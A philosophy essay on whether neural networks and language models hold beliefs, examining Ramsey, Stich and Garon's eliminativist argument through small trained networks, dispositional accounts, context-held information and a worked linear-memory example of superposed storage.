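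The condition on the output is therefore essential. Network A's output for "Fish have fleas" is below 0.1, so the network does not count as believing that fish have fleas. It might count as disbelieving it, and an output near 0.5 would indicate neither belief nor disbelief.

A high output may not be enough for belief. Ramsey and colleagues chose to interpret 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", but they could have swapped the labels without changing anything inside the trained network. The network also doesn't draw conclusions from its output or act on it. In Schwitzgebel's terms, Network A has at most a small part of the dispositional stereotype for believing that dogs have fur.

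A language model fits much more of the stereotype, because it can use a fact in answering questions, drawing inferences and giving advice. But its saying "true" is a less reliable sign of belief, since a model playing a flat-earther may say that the Earth is flat. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that when a model's answers shift from one conversation to another, the reason may be that what it says differs from what it believes. Chalmers suggests treating some unstable answers as cases of in-between believing.

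For such systems, a better condition than "the output is 'true'" would be that the model treats p as true across a wide range of tasks. This condition is vaguer, but the ordinary concept of belief is vague too.

### Answers that training did not include

Network A's training statements involve three animals and seven features, which makes 21 possible combinations. The training covered 16 of them. Ramsey and colleagues report results for two of the other five. The network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

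Robert Audi distinguishes already having a belief from being disposed to form it when asked. By the formal definition, the network already believed that cats have legs, because its weights were in place before anyone asked and presenting the statement did not change them.

This belief has a different training history from the ones the network learned directly, but it is hard to find any difference between them inside the network. The codes for "Dogs have legs" and "Cats have legs" each switch on eight input units, six of which they share. The network classifies each statement in a single pass through the same hidden units. It has no separate record of either, so it can't be said to look up the fact about dogs but derive the one about cats.

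Someone who holds the storage reading could require that history, and Egan mentions learning history in her account of standing beliefs. The requirement has some appeal, because a network with random weights might give a high output for a few true statements by luck, and it would be odd to say it knew about dogs. But requiring a separate lesson for each belief would be too strict. The network got "Cats have legs" right because of what it had learned about cats and dogs, and people also form many of their most ordinary beliefs without a separate lesson. A dispositionalist can accept the answer about cats as a belief.

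Language models offer a clearer place to draw the line between already believing an answer and having to work it out. When a model works through a problem in writing, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If it gets 37 × 24 right only after writing out the intermediate steps, it is like Joe, who has to do the sum before he believes the answer. If it gives the right answer immediately, there is a stronger case that it already believed it. This is close to Dennett's test of swift derivation, but the line is just as blurred, since a single pass through a large model can itself involve several steps.

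### Skills in the same weights

NETtalk's weights gave it the ability to pronounce written English. This ability is a lasting disposition that manifests in activation patterns, but few people would say that it consists of beliefs.

Smolensky distinguished two forms of knowledge held in a network's connections. One is like a skill, as when a fluent speaker's connections satisfy a great many constraints of grammar and meaning at the same time. The other is knowledge of rules that a person can recall and follow one at a time, as a beginner in a foreign language does. Here the connections can recreate an activation pattern that encodes the rule, and the system then interprets it. With enough practice, the connections do the task directly, before the slower process of recalling the rule begins.

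His discussion of children's verbs illustrates the difference. Young children often say "went" correctly and later start saying "goed". This is surprising if they have a stored rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", but less so if the skill depends on everything else stored in the same connections. While a child knows few verbs, many of them irregular, the connections produce "went" reliably. Once she has learned many regular verbs, strong connections push towards "-ed", and the old ones are too weak to produce "went" reliably until further experience adjusts them.

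Finding a disposition in the weights therefore doesn't show that it is a belief. The formal definition excludes NETtalk because its inputs are letters and its outputs are sounds, rather than propositions and verdicts on them. The definition also allows a person to have a skill without a belief about the same subject, as when someone uses the past tense perfectly but has no opinion about the rule for forming it.

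The problem is harder for Beckmann's version, because it identifies beliefs with associations rather than with verdicts on propositions. He contrasts weights that store something to recall with weights that specify a pattern to detect. It would be odd, for instance, to say that the weights of an image network that recognises circles retrieve information about circles. But any matrix of weights can be read either way, because two ways of calculating its output give the same result. One calculates each output by combining all the inputs, which looks like detection. The other multiplies each input by its own row of weights and adds up the rows, which looks like recall.

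To separate the two, Beckmann proposes measuring how far a feature depends on a single input:

connectivity ratio = largest weight leading to the feature / sum of all weights leading to it

The calculation ignores minus signs. If the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests recall. Four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests detection. Beckmann notes that researchers would first have to identify the features, since individual units rarely correspond to a single feature. Beckmann also notes that it is an open empirical question whether the ratio marks a real boundary.

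Even if it does, it will probably not be the boundary between belief and skill. A network that pronounces English might have a strong, direct association from "ph" to an "f" sound, which would count as recall but still be part of a skill. The association between Jordan and basketball is a better candidate for belief because the model can use it to judge whether something is true.

### What a language model holds in its context

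In the small networks described so far, each new input replaces the previous activation pattern, but language models can use information from earlier in a conversation. Suppose a user mentions that her sister Anna has moved to Lisbon, and an hour later asks for a good time to call Anna. A capable model will take the time in Lisbon into account. The information about Anna is in the context, the text the model receives as input. The model's weights contain nothing about her and have not changed during the conversation.

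The model reaches this information through attention. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in the version published in 2026, attention works layer by layer, adding information from earlier words to the activations for each later one. Systems usually cache some of these activations to avoid recalculating them for every new word, so the cached activations for "Lisbon" can remain while the model writes several paragraphs about something else.

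Cached activations are a third kind of storage, less permanent than the weights but still available after the step that computed them. They hold more than a transcript of the text would, because they already combine information from different words.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They also trained classifiers, called probes, to work out the position from the model's activations. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers notes that when researchers altered the activations to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the model's moves changed to match. What the model has learned about Othello in general is in its weights, but the position in a particular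 game is in its activations.

Is the information about Anna a dispositional or an occurrent belief? It seems to be dispositional while the model is writing about something else, because it is available but idle. It becomes occurrent when the model draws on it to answer the question about the call. If so, it is a mistake to equate dispositional belief with the weights and occurrent belief with activations in general. The formal definition can accommodate the example by including the context, c:

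the model believes p in context c if and only if h_W(c, x_p) is in R_p and its verdict on p, given c, is "true"

The causal base of the disposition now includes the context as well as the weights. The disposition for "Paris is in France" may need only the weights, but the one for "Anna lives in Lisbon" needs both.

Critics could reply that the context is more like a notebook than a memory. If a system deletes its cache and keeps the text, the model can rebuild the same activations by processing the text again, much as a person rereads her notes. Many philosophers hesitate to say that people believe whatever is in their notebooks. But attention makes earlier words available at every step, without any decision to consult them, so in this respect the context is more like something a person is keeping in mind.

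The answer also depends on what the believer is. In a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people converse with virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with abstract models or hardware. He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs". Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the related case of the characters that language models simulate. Jonathan Birch has argued that no lasting mind can be identified with such a character, partly because several models may take turns producing one conversation. If the believer is tied to the conversation, as Chalmers thinks, then the information about Anna belongs to it as much as anything in the weights does, and that information could survive a switch to another copy of the model.

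The context also bears on whether the dispositions in the weights are beliefs at all. Grace Helton has argued that a believer ought to revise any belief given strong contrary evidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't, so a state the believer can't revise in this way isn't a belief. A language model's weights are normally fixed while people use it, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from its context. They conclude that, on Helton's view, a language model could have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. The weights would hold only unchanging representations that guide what the model does.

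That conclusion seems too strong. If a user presents good evidence that a museum has closed, a model that would otherwise have said it was open may say it is closed for the rest of the conversation. The model's disposition to judge the matter does respond to evidence, though the change is lost with the context. Similarly, some people with severe amnesia can follow new evidence while they have it in mind but forget it by the next day, and they still believe what they learned at school.

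## The argument that stored dispositions are not separate causes

Ramsey and colleagues grant that a trained network has lasting dispositions to produce activation patterns, but they deny that these dispositions are beliefs. They argue that a belief can contribute to one conclusion and not to another, and they see no way for a network's dispositions to do the same.

Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, later presented the argument as a pair of premises, one about folk psychology and one about networks. With the remaining steps filled in, it goes like this:

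1. According to folk psychology, beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause other attitudes and behavior.
2. Networks of a certain kind contain no such states.
3. So if networks of that kind give the best account of human belief and memory, people have no states that fit folk psychology's description of beliefs.
4. The mismatch would be so deep that we should conclude that there are no beliefs, rather than that we were wrong about what beliefs are like.

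The argument concludes only that if such networks are good models of the mind, then there are no beliefs. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the networks would turn out to be good models. They quote John Haugeland's remark that "one man's ponens is another man's tollens". An eliminativist can start from the success of the networks and conclude that there are no beliefs, but someone who is sure that there are beliefs can use the same conditional to conclude that the networks are not good models of the human mind.

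This also gives Ramsey and colleagues a quick answer to critics who doubted the networks as models of memory. Some doubted that a network could go from storing twenty facts to hundreds of thousands, which language models have since done. Others pointed out that a person can learn where the car keys are by being told once, whereas a small network needs a lot of retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that if the networks are bad models of people, the conditional is still true, and they "win by default". The logic is correct, but if the networks are bad models of people, the conditional gives nobody a reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

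The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. Their storage must be distributed, which excludes localist networks. They must be subsymbolic, Smolensky's word for networks whose individual hidden units and weights do not stand for anything in particular. And researchers must be offering them as accounts of thinking itself, not of the mechanism that implements it. A network could in principle implement a semantic network, much as a chip runs a program, and each proposition would then still have its own node in the semantic network. Ramsey and colleagues are concerned with networks meant to replace the semantic network.

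Step 4 is the least secure, though steps 1 to 3 do not depend on it. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding whether a failed theory misdescribed real things or described things that never existed. They suggest checking whether anything in the new theory resembles what the old one described. Scientists once explained heat by caloric, an elastic fluid, and nothing in the theory of moving molecules that replaced it is much like a fluid. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, but admit that this is a judgment call. William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the folk theory and still say that beliefs exist. Stich later decided that the question probably has no answer, because settling it would take a correct theory of what a word like "belief" refers to when the theory behind it is badly mistaken, and he no longer thought there was one.

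### What people expect of beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues call the claim in step 1 propositional modularity. Beliefs are semantically interpretable if they have content and that content affects what they do. For example, someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow there, will typically conclude that the train will be late. The example of John, who went to the kitchen because he believed there was beer in the refrigerator, illustrates the causal part of the claim.

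Functional discreteness is the part that causes trouble for networks. Ramsey and colleagues explain it through examples, which contain three different demands.

Beliefs can change separately, meaning that a person can gain or lose one belief while the others stay as they are. For example, Henry might wake from a nap and have completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but have forgotten nothing else. Anyone could understand this description. Ramsey and colleagues allow that a belief may need a background of others, since someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators could not believe that the car keys were in the refrigerator.

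Egan thinks the demand needs a further qualification. In her version, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, so he must also have forgotten that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. These count as different beliefs, so it is doubtful that anyone ever loses exactly one. A weaker demand survives, because forgetting about the phone need not affect what Henry believes about kangaroos.

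Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it there, but she also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either pair of attitudes could have caused her to go, and perhaps both did. Or only the wish to see her assistant may have had any effect, even though she would have gone for the e-mail if he had been away. This last possibility is an example of selective activity, in which only some of a person's attitudes have an effect in a given episode.

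A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Or he may have worked this out earlier and now be reporting a belief he already had. If he reaches the same conclusion from his belief about the hotel on one occasion and from his belief about the train on another, his beliefs have a variable role.

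If propositional modularity is true, it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role in an episode, and the question has a definite answer. Stich, following Andy Clark, calls this the principle of individual efficacy. Clark suggested asking whether the person would have acted the same way without the belief, but this test runs into difficulty when another belief would have caused the same action.

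The examples are convincing as descriptions of how people talk about reasons, but it is less obvious that there is typically a definite answer about which reason a person acted on. Alice may be unable to say why she went to the office, and there may not always be a hidden fact about which of her reasons led her to go. People usually assume that there is one, though, for instance when they wonder whether a friend visited out of affection or because he needed a loan.

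### Sixteen statements in one network

Network A is the small network that learned to judge sixteen statements about animals. Of its 73 weights, 64 connect the input units to the hidden units, 4 lead to the output unit, and 5 are biases. In each statement's code, the first eight digits stand for the animal and the last eight for the feature:

| Statement | Animal | Feature | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
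| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Cats have fins | 11001100 | 00001100 | false |
| Cats have legs (not in the training set) | 11001100 | 00111100 | true |
| Cats have scales (not in the training set) | 11001100 | 00110000 | false |
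| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

A semantic network can answer one question while the node for another proposition stays inactive. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in one of Network A's answers, because the network's storage is distributed.

The codes show how much the statements share. The network uses 41 weights to judge "Dogs have fur". It uses 33 to judge "Fish have scales", the statement in the training set that has the least in common with "Dogs have fur". Of those 33, 17 are also at work while the network judges "Dogs have fur", and the other 16 contribute nothing to that judgment. There seems to be no good answer to whether the belief that fish have scales is active or idle during that judgment, which supports Ramsey and colleagues. The 17 shared weights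 take part in every judgment the network makes, because the first two input units are on for all three animals.

The network's correct answers on statements outside the training set have a simple source. The total input to a hidden unit is a sum, with one part from the animal's code, one part from the feature's code, and the bias. For each hidden unit, therefore:

total for "Cats have legs" = total for "Dogs have legs" + total for "Cats have fur" − total for "Dogs have fur"

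The three statements on the right were all in the training set, so learning them also fixed the network's hidden pattern for "Cats have legs". This is a problem for separate change, because no adjustment of the weights can give "Cats have legs" a new hidden pattern and leave the other three exactly where they were. Retraining might still reverse only the answer about cats' legs, by shifting the boundary between "true" and "false" or by moving the other patterns a little, but the network could not forget this fact as cleanly as Henry forgets where his keys are.

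Some of this entanglement may come from the choice of statements and codes. The features that fish have (scales, fins and gills) each have two 1s in their code, while those that dogs and cats have (fur, paws, legs and fleas) have four or six. One rule therefore gives the right answer to all sixteen training statements, and also to the statements about cats' legs and cats' scales: a statement is true if the animal is a fish or the feature code has more than two 1s, but not both. This rule has the same form as the two-input problem that the hand-built network solved.

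If Network A learned something like this rule, it is not surprising that nobody can find sixteen separate beliefs in it, because a person who relied on the rule would not use sixteen separate beliefs either. A fairer test of whether distributed storage prevents beliefs from being separate would have used facts that no common rule predicts, such as the birthdays of one's friends.

### Adding one more fact

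Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could easily point to the part that held the extra proposition. But they report that the differences between these two networks' weights "are many and widespread" and do not correspond systematically to the added belief. They also argue that networks that share a belief need not have anything else in common that would make them a natural kind.

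Stich had made a similar point two years earlier in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a short commentary on Smolensky. Suppose someone who believed that the hippie touched the debutante comes to think that he didn't. A model that stores sentences can record this by adding a "not" to the old sentence. When researchers retrain a network to answer "no" instead of "yes", weights change throughout the network, and generally no stable group of elements represents the proposition both before and after.

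The differences between Networks A and B do not show how much a network has to change to acquire one belief, because Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of training Network A further. Training normally starts from random weights, so unless both networks started with the same ones, they would probably have differed widely even if they had learned exactly the same sixteen statements.

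In this case, the answer is very little. The ninth and tenth input units are on for "Fish have eggs" but off for all sixteen original statements. Eight weights lead out of these two units, and since an input of 0 contributes nothing, changing them cannot affect any of the original answers. Suppose a researcher takes Network A and, for each hidden unit, sets the weights from these two inputs so that they add up to the weight from the fourteenth:

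w₉ + w₁₀ = w₁₄

The code for eggs switches on inputs 9, 10 and 13, and the code for fins switches on 13 and 14. The eggs code now has the same effect on the hidden units as the fins code, so the network classifies "Fish have eggs" as true and the same claim about cats and dogs as false. Slightly different weights would give "Fish have eggs" a hidden pattern of its own. The network has gained a belief, while its hidden patterns and answers for the original sixteen statements are unchanged.

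This works because the new statement happens to use two inputs that the others don't use, and it would not work for "Cats have legs". But the example shows that a network like this one can sometimes meet the requirement that beliefs change separately, depending on how much the new fact shares with the old ones.

On the dispositional proposal, one belief could change separately even if weights changed throughout the network. The proposal identifies beliefs with dispositions, and different weights can ground the same disposition. Networks A and B both answer correctly on the original sixteen statements, so they have the same dispositions to judge those statements true or false, but they differ on the seventeenth. A network can change many weights at once while keeping all but one of its verdicts.

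### The reply to the dispositional proposal

Ramsey and colleagues return to the Clouseau example in reply to the proposal. Clouseau may have reached his conclusion using his belief about the train, his belief about the hotel, or both, or he may have reached it long ago. Ramsey and colleagues doubt that the dispositional account can capture any of these distinctions.

When a network receives an input p, it takes on a particular activation pattern. It may also be disposed to take on other patterns when it receives q (the train is out of service) or r (the hotel is closed). Ramsey and colleagues do not see what it would mean to say that these other dispositions do, or do not, help cause the network's response to p. Nor can they make sense of the idea that the disposition for q but not r helped on one occasion, and the disposition for r but not q on another. They conclude that the disposition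 behind one pattern is "functionally inseparable" from the disposition behind another, so neither can be a belief. They concede that a hidden system of separate coding might still be found, but say that critics would have to show that this was likely.

A disposition might count as active in either of two senses. In the first, the disposition for q is active only when it manifests, that is, when the network produces the pattern for q. Network A takes one statement at a time, so while it is processing p, all its other beliefs are idle. In the second, which O'Brien and Opie's description of stored information suggests, a disposition is active whenever the weights that ground it are in use. Every belief in Network A is then at least partly active all the time, because of the 17 weights that take part in every judgment. In either sense, the belief about the train could never contribute to a conclusion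 while the belief about the hotel stayed idle.

According to Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, the argument depends on the inference that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then so are all the other representations they encode. Forster and Saidel reject this inference, and it seems wrong as a general rule. A person uses her lips and tongue both to whistle and to speak, but her ability to speak is inactive while she whistles.

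This comparison explains how a belief could be inactive even while the network is using the weights that hold it, but not how a stored belief about the hotel could contribute to a conclusion about the butler. An account of Clouseau's case has to explain both.

Network A is a poor place to look for an explanation because it does not infer one thing from another. It produces a verdict on each statement in a single pass, and that verdict has no effect on the next. Ramsey and colleagues themselves call their networks "tiny toys". They are right that the distinctions in Clouseau's case do not clearly apply to Network A, but those distinctions would not clearly apply to any system that never draws conclusions from its beliefs.

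### The same input always gets the same treatment

Even if Network A stored every fact separately, it would still fail the demand for a variable role. After training, its weights W stay fixed and it keeps no trace of earlier inputs, so the hidden pattern h_W(x) and the output y_W(x) depend only on the input x. If the network receives the same statement on Monday and Thursday, every unit takes the same value and every weight makes the same contribution both times, so any stored belief plays the same role on both days.

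A hand-built localist network shows that this does not depend on distributed storage. Suppose one input unit switches on when someone asks whether the butler is lying. It connects with weight 1 to each of two hidden units, one for the closed hotel and one for the cancelled train. The output unit adds the two hidden activations, and any positive total means "yes".

In this network, setting the weight to the hotel unit to 0 removes the belief about the hotel and leaves the one about the train. The output falls from 2 to 1, which still means "yes". If the network also has a unit for the belief that cats have fur, and the question about the butler has no connection to it, that unit stays inactive. The network therefore meets the requirements of separate change and selective activity. But as long as it has both beliefs about the butler's story, both units are active whenever the question is asked,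 so it can only model a Clouseau who relies on both.

The remedy is to let something other than the question vary. Suppose Clouseau has just walked past the shuttered hotel, or has just heard someone complain about the trains. The network can have an extra input for each reminder, with a connection of weight 1 to the matching hidden unit, and each hidden unit can have a bias of −1. Using the simple function that turns negative sums into 0:

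| Question | Hotel reminder | Train reminder | Hotel unit | Train unit | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The same question now gets the same answer by three different routes, though the weights never change. This seems to be all that folk psychology requires. When people say that Clouseau reasoned from the hotel on one day and from the train on another, they do not mean that everything else about him and his surroundings was the same on both days.

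In a semantic network, too, activation spreads the same way every time a search starts from the same nodes, with the same links and no leftover activity, unless chance plays a part. So the demand for a variable role does not by itself favor these older models over networks with distributed storage.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, note that a network's behavior depends on the initial activation of its units as well as on its weights. In Network A, earlier activity makes no difference to the next answer, but in recurrent networks it can. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, discusses a recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman built to predict the next word in a sequence. Its "context units" carry information about earlier words, so each occurrence of a word has its own internal representation. After a passage about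 hotels, a network of this type could process a question about the butler differently than it would after a passage about trains, even if it answered "yes" both times.

The difference in activation would not show that a stored belief about the hotel was responsible on the first occasion, since it might only reflect a recent use of the word "hotel". To credit the stored belief, one would have to distinguish its contribution from that of everything else in the same weights, and the method of storage does matter for that.

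Even so, the difficulty comes from only one aspect of distributed storage. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem with explaining a network's behavior by particular stored information arises because storage is superpositional, not because it is distributed. Storage is superpositional when the same weights help to store many items. If an item were instead spread over a hundred weights that stored nothing else, a researcher could delete it or check whether it was active. The eight weights that can add "Fish have eggs" to Network A come close to this.

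The argument that the network lacks selective activity therefore depends on its shared weights. Stored dispositions in Network A lack a variable role because the network has no memory or context. Separate change is a matter of degree. Clouseau's case combines selective activity with a variable role, so it makes the network look worse than its storage alone would.

Memory also allows a more direct answer to Ramsey and colleagues. If a network can feed its responses back in as input, then when asked about the butler it might produce the pattern for "The hotel is closed" on one occasion and the pattern for "The train is out of service" on another, before it reaches its conclusion. A language model that reasons in writing can do something similar by writing one sentence or the other before it answers. The stored belief would then contribute by becoming occurrent, and the activation patterns are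 separate events even if the dispositions behind them share all their weights. Ramsey and colleagues refused to identify beliefs with activation patterns because patterns do not last, but this objection does not apply to occurrent beliefs, which can be brief.

That leaves beliefs that influence a conclusion without ever producing their own activation pattern. Suppose Clouseau distrusts the butler's story as soon as he hears it, because of everything he knows about the village, and no thought of the hotel or the train occurs to him, even unconsciously. If his knowledge is stored in shared weights, there may be no fact about whether his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train was responsible. But it is also much less clear that people would expect there to be such a fact in this case.

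## Whether beliefs stored in the same weights can act separately

Ramsey and colleagues expected critics to question the inference that, because the same weights store many propositions, no stored proposition can act without the others. One objection compared a network to a computer running a word processor. The computer may scatter parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone with a complete list of their contents would struggle to locate a particular sentence. But anyone who understood the system could erase that sentence without changing the others. Perhaps a network also stores propositions separately, in a code that nobody has noticed.

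Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not come close to ruling out a hidden code, and that if someone found one, their argument "would be seriously undermined". But they thought critics had to show that such a code was likely, not merely possible.

That seems partly fair, since almost anything might be hidden in a list of weights. But their own premise is that something is absent, and much of their evidence was that the weights looked entangled. If separately stored facts would look just as entangled, the weights' appearance isn't evidence either way. The word processor example doesn't settle this, because each address holds part of only one sentence at a time. A system in which every weight helps to store every item would be a better test.

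### Two opinions in four weights

The following memory is an illustration, much simpler than any network in the debate. It has four inputs and one output unit, with no hidden units, bias or squashing function, so its answer is just the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. It stores two of Inspector Clouseau's opinions, that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. An answer of 1 means that he is sure, 0.5 that he half believes it, and 0 that he has no opinion. Each question has its own code, or cue:

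hotel cue: k₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)

train cue: k₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

To store an opinion, one multiplies its cue by the desired answer and adds the result to the weights. If Clouseau is sure about the hotel and half believes the story about the train, the weights are:

w = 1·k₁ + 0.5·k₂ = (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25)

The hotel cue then produces ½(0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1, and the train cue produces ½(0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.5. Both answers are right, although every weight helps to store both opinions. Nobody could tell from the first weight alone that 0.5 of it came from the opinion about the hotel and 0.25 from the opinion about the train.

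Now suppose Clouseau forgets about the train. Subtracting 0.5·k₂ turns the weights into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). All four have changed, but the hotel answer is still 1, and the train answer is now 0. The memory therefore meets the requirement that one belief can change without the other.

The deletion works because the two cues don't overlap. Their overlap is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which here is ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. This means the cues are at right angles, so the weights can be described by their coordinates along k₁, k₂ and two further directions at right angles to both. In these coordinates the weights are (1, 0.5, 0, 0), and each opinion has its own coordinate. This is the kind of hidden code the critics had in mind, since it isn't visible in the list of weights but is easy to find for anyone who knows the cues.

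Whether the opinions are separate depends on the weights and the cues together. The weights alone don't settle it, because they can be divided in more than one way. For example, the same weights are also 0.75 times (1, 1, 0, 0) plus 0.25 times (0, 0, 1, 1), and neither of those parts is an opinion about anything. Dividing the weights by cue is not arbitrary, because the cues are what the memory receives when someone asks about the hotel or the train.

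### When the cues overlap

If the train cue is (1, 0, 0, 0) instead and the hotel cue stays the same, the weights become k₁ + 0.5·(1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The hotel answer is then 1.25 when it should be 1. The train answer is 1 when it should be 0.5, so Clouseau has become certain about the train only because he is certain about the hotel.

The general formula makes the source of the error clear. Let the memory store m items with cues k₁ to k_m, each of length 1 (its squared entries add up to 1), and desired answers a₁ to a_m:

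w = a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + … + a_m k_m

answer to kᵢ = w · kᵢ = aᵢ + the sum of aⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ) over every other item j

The dot stands for the overlap of two lists of numbers. The first term is the desired answer, and the rest is interference. Here the cues have an overlap of 0.5, so the hotel answer is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and the train answer is 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.

| Memory | Weights | Hotel answer | Train answer |
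| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cues at right angles | (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, after subtracting 0.5·k₂ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping cues | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1 |
| The same, after subtracting 0.5·k₂ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overlapping cues, after a corrected deletion | (0, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83) | 1.25 | 0 |

When the cues overlap, the train opinion occupies only one weight. The two opinions therefore share one weight instead of four, yet they now interfere when they did not before. Interference depends on how much the cues overlap, which the number of shared weights does not reliably indicate.

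Simple deletion no longer works either. Subtracting what the train opinion added to the weights changes the hotel answer from 1.25 to 1 and leaves the train answer at 0.5, so Clouseau still half believes the opinion that the deletion was meant to remove. Someone who knows both cues can instead subtract (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓). This removes the train answer and leaves the hotel answer unchanged, because the subtracted vector has no overlap with the hotel cue. A correction of this type exists as long as the cue for the fact being changed is not a weighted sum of the other cues. In Network A, the code for "Cats have legs" is such a sum, so no change to the weights leading into the hidden units can alter only its hidden pattern.

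Interference is also useful, because the overlap that can spoil stored answers can also produce correct answers that were never stored. If the memory stores only the opinion about the hotel, its weights are all 0.5, and the train cue (1, 0, 0, 0) produces 0.5, the desired answer. Network A's correct answer about cats' legs came from overlapping codes in much the same way. If the cues are at right angles, learning about the hotel doesn't affect any other answer, so the memory can't generalise.

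In a 2023 note, Anthropic makes a related distinction between two meanings of "distributed representation". One is composition, roughly building representations from shared parts, and the other is superposition, in which different items occupy the same space. Anthropic describes a trade-off between the two and says that they generalise very differently. In Ramsey and colleagues' networks, "Dogs have legs" and "Cats have legs" share most of their active inputs, so much of the entanglement comes from shared parts. Some of this entanglement is desirable in a believer. If Clouseau learned that all the village's businesses had closed, he ought to change his opinion about the hotel too.

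With four weights, at most four cues can be at right angles to one another, so a fifth must overlap with at least one of the others. In a larger memory, the number of cues at right angles is still limited to the number of weights, but the overlaps beyond that limit can be smaller. If each cue has n entries of equal size with random signs, two cues typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 weights. A hundred other items, each with an answer of 1 or −1, would then shift a given answer by about 0.1, and ten thousand would shift it by about 1, as much as the answer itself. Opinions in such a memory are nearly separate when there are few of them and become less so as more are added.

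Language models probably rely on near-separateness of this sort in their activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* discusses, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles. The hypothesis would help explain why individual units are hard to interpret. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 units, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them.

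### Whether the idle opinion is really idle

An opinion that can be deleted separately may still be active when another is being used. The formula suggests measuring an item's activity by its contribution to the answer, which is aⱼ(kⱼ · x) for item j and input x. The train opinion contributes nothing to the answer about the hotel if the cues are at right angles, but it contributes 0.25 every time if they overlap as in the second example. So, at least by this measure, the memory with cues at right angles meets the demand for selective activity, and the memory with overlapping cues does not.

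A critic could say that a belief can be active even when its total contribution is zero. In the memory with separate cues, the train opinion adds 0.125 to the hotel answer through each of the first two weights and subtracts 0.125 through each of the other two. On this view, the train opinion acts on the hotel answer through all four weights, even though the effects cancel.

The difficulty gets worse if Clouseau becomes sure about the train as well. The weights are then k₁ + k₂ = (1, 1, 0, 0). The hotel cue sends ½ through each of the first two weights, so the output unit receives ½ + ½ = 1. The train cue does the same, because the two cues differ only at the third and fourth inputs, where the weights are 0. Someone who saw only what reaches the output unit couldn't tell which belief Clouseau was reporting.

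Even so, subtracting k₁ would reduce the hotel answer to 0 and leave the train answer at 1, which is enough to pass Andy Clark's test. In an example from Stich, a man who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called if he hadn't seen the crash, but would have called even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. Likewise, without the hotel opinion in the linear memory, Clouseau would not have given his answer about the hotel.

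Ramsey and colleagues would probably reply that although the opinions make separate differences to what the memory does, folk psychology also expects a separate process for each opinion, which the memory lacks. This reply has some force against a memory with one output unit, where so little happens between question and answer that there is hardly anything for separate processes to consist of. It has less force against systems that go through distinct states before reaching a conclusion.

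### Forster and Saidel's network and Ramsey's reply

In 1994, Forster and Saidel presented a network of their own as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread across the network. She takes it to show that beliefs could be functionally discrete without being realised by discrete parts of the network. She also says that Ramsey and colleagues never argue that a representation must be a separate part of the network to have effects. In the original argument, they need this assumption to infer from the absence of separate parts that a particular stored representation plays no causal role.

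Forster and Saidel's example was meant to challenge the inference that if weights are active, the representations stored in them are active too. Ramsey, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Eliminative Materialism*, later credited them with the view that sufficiently sophisticated analysis can identify which stored information is causally relevant. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, they concluded that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories with different limitations and will develop together.

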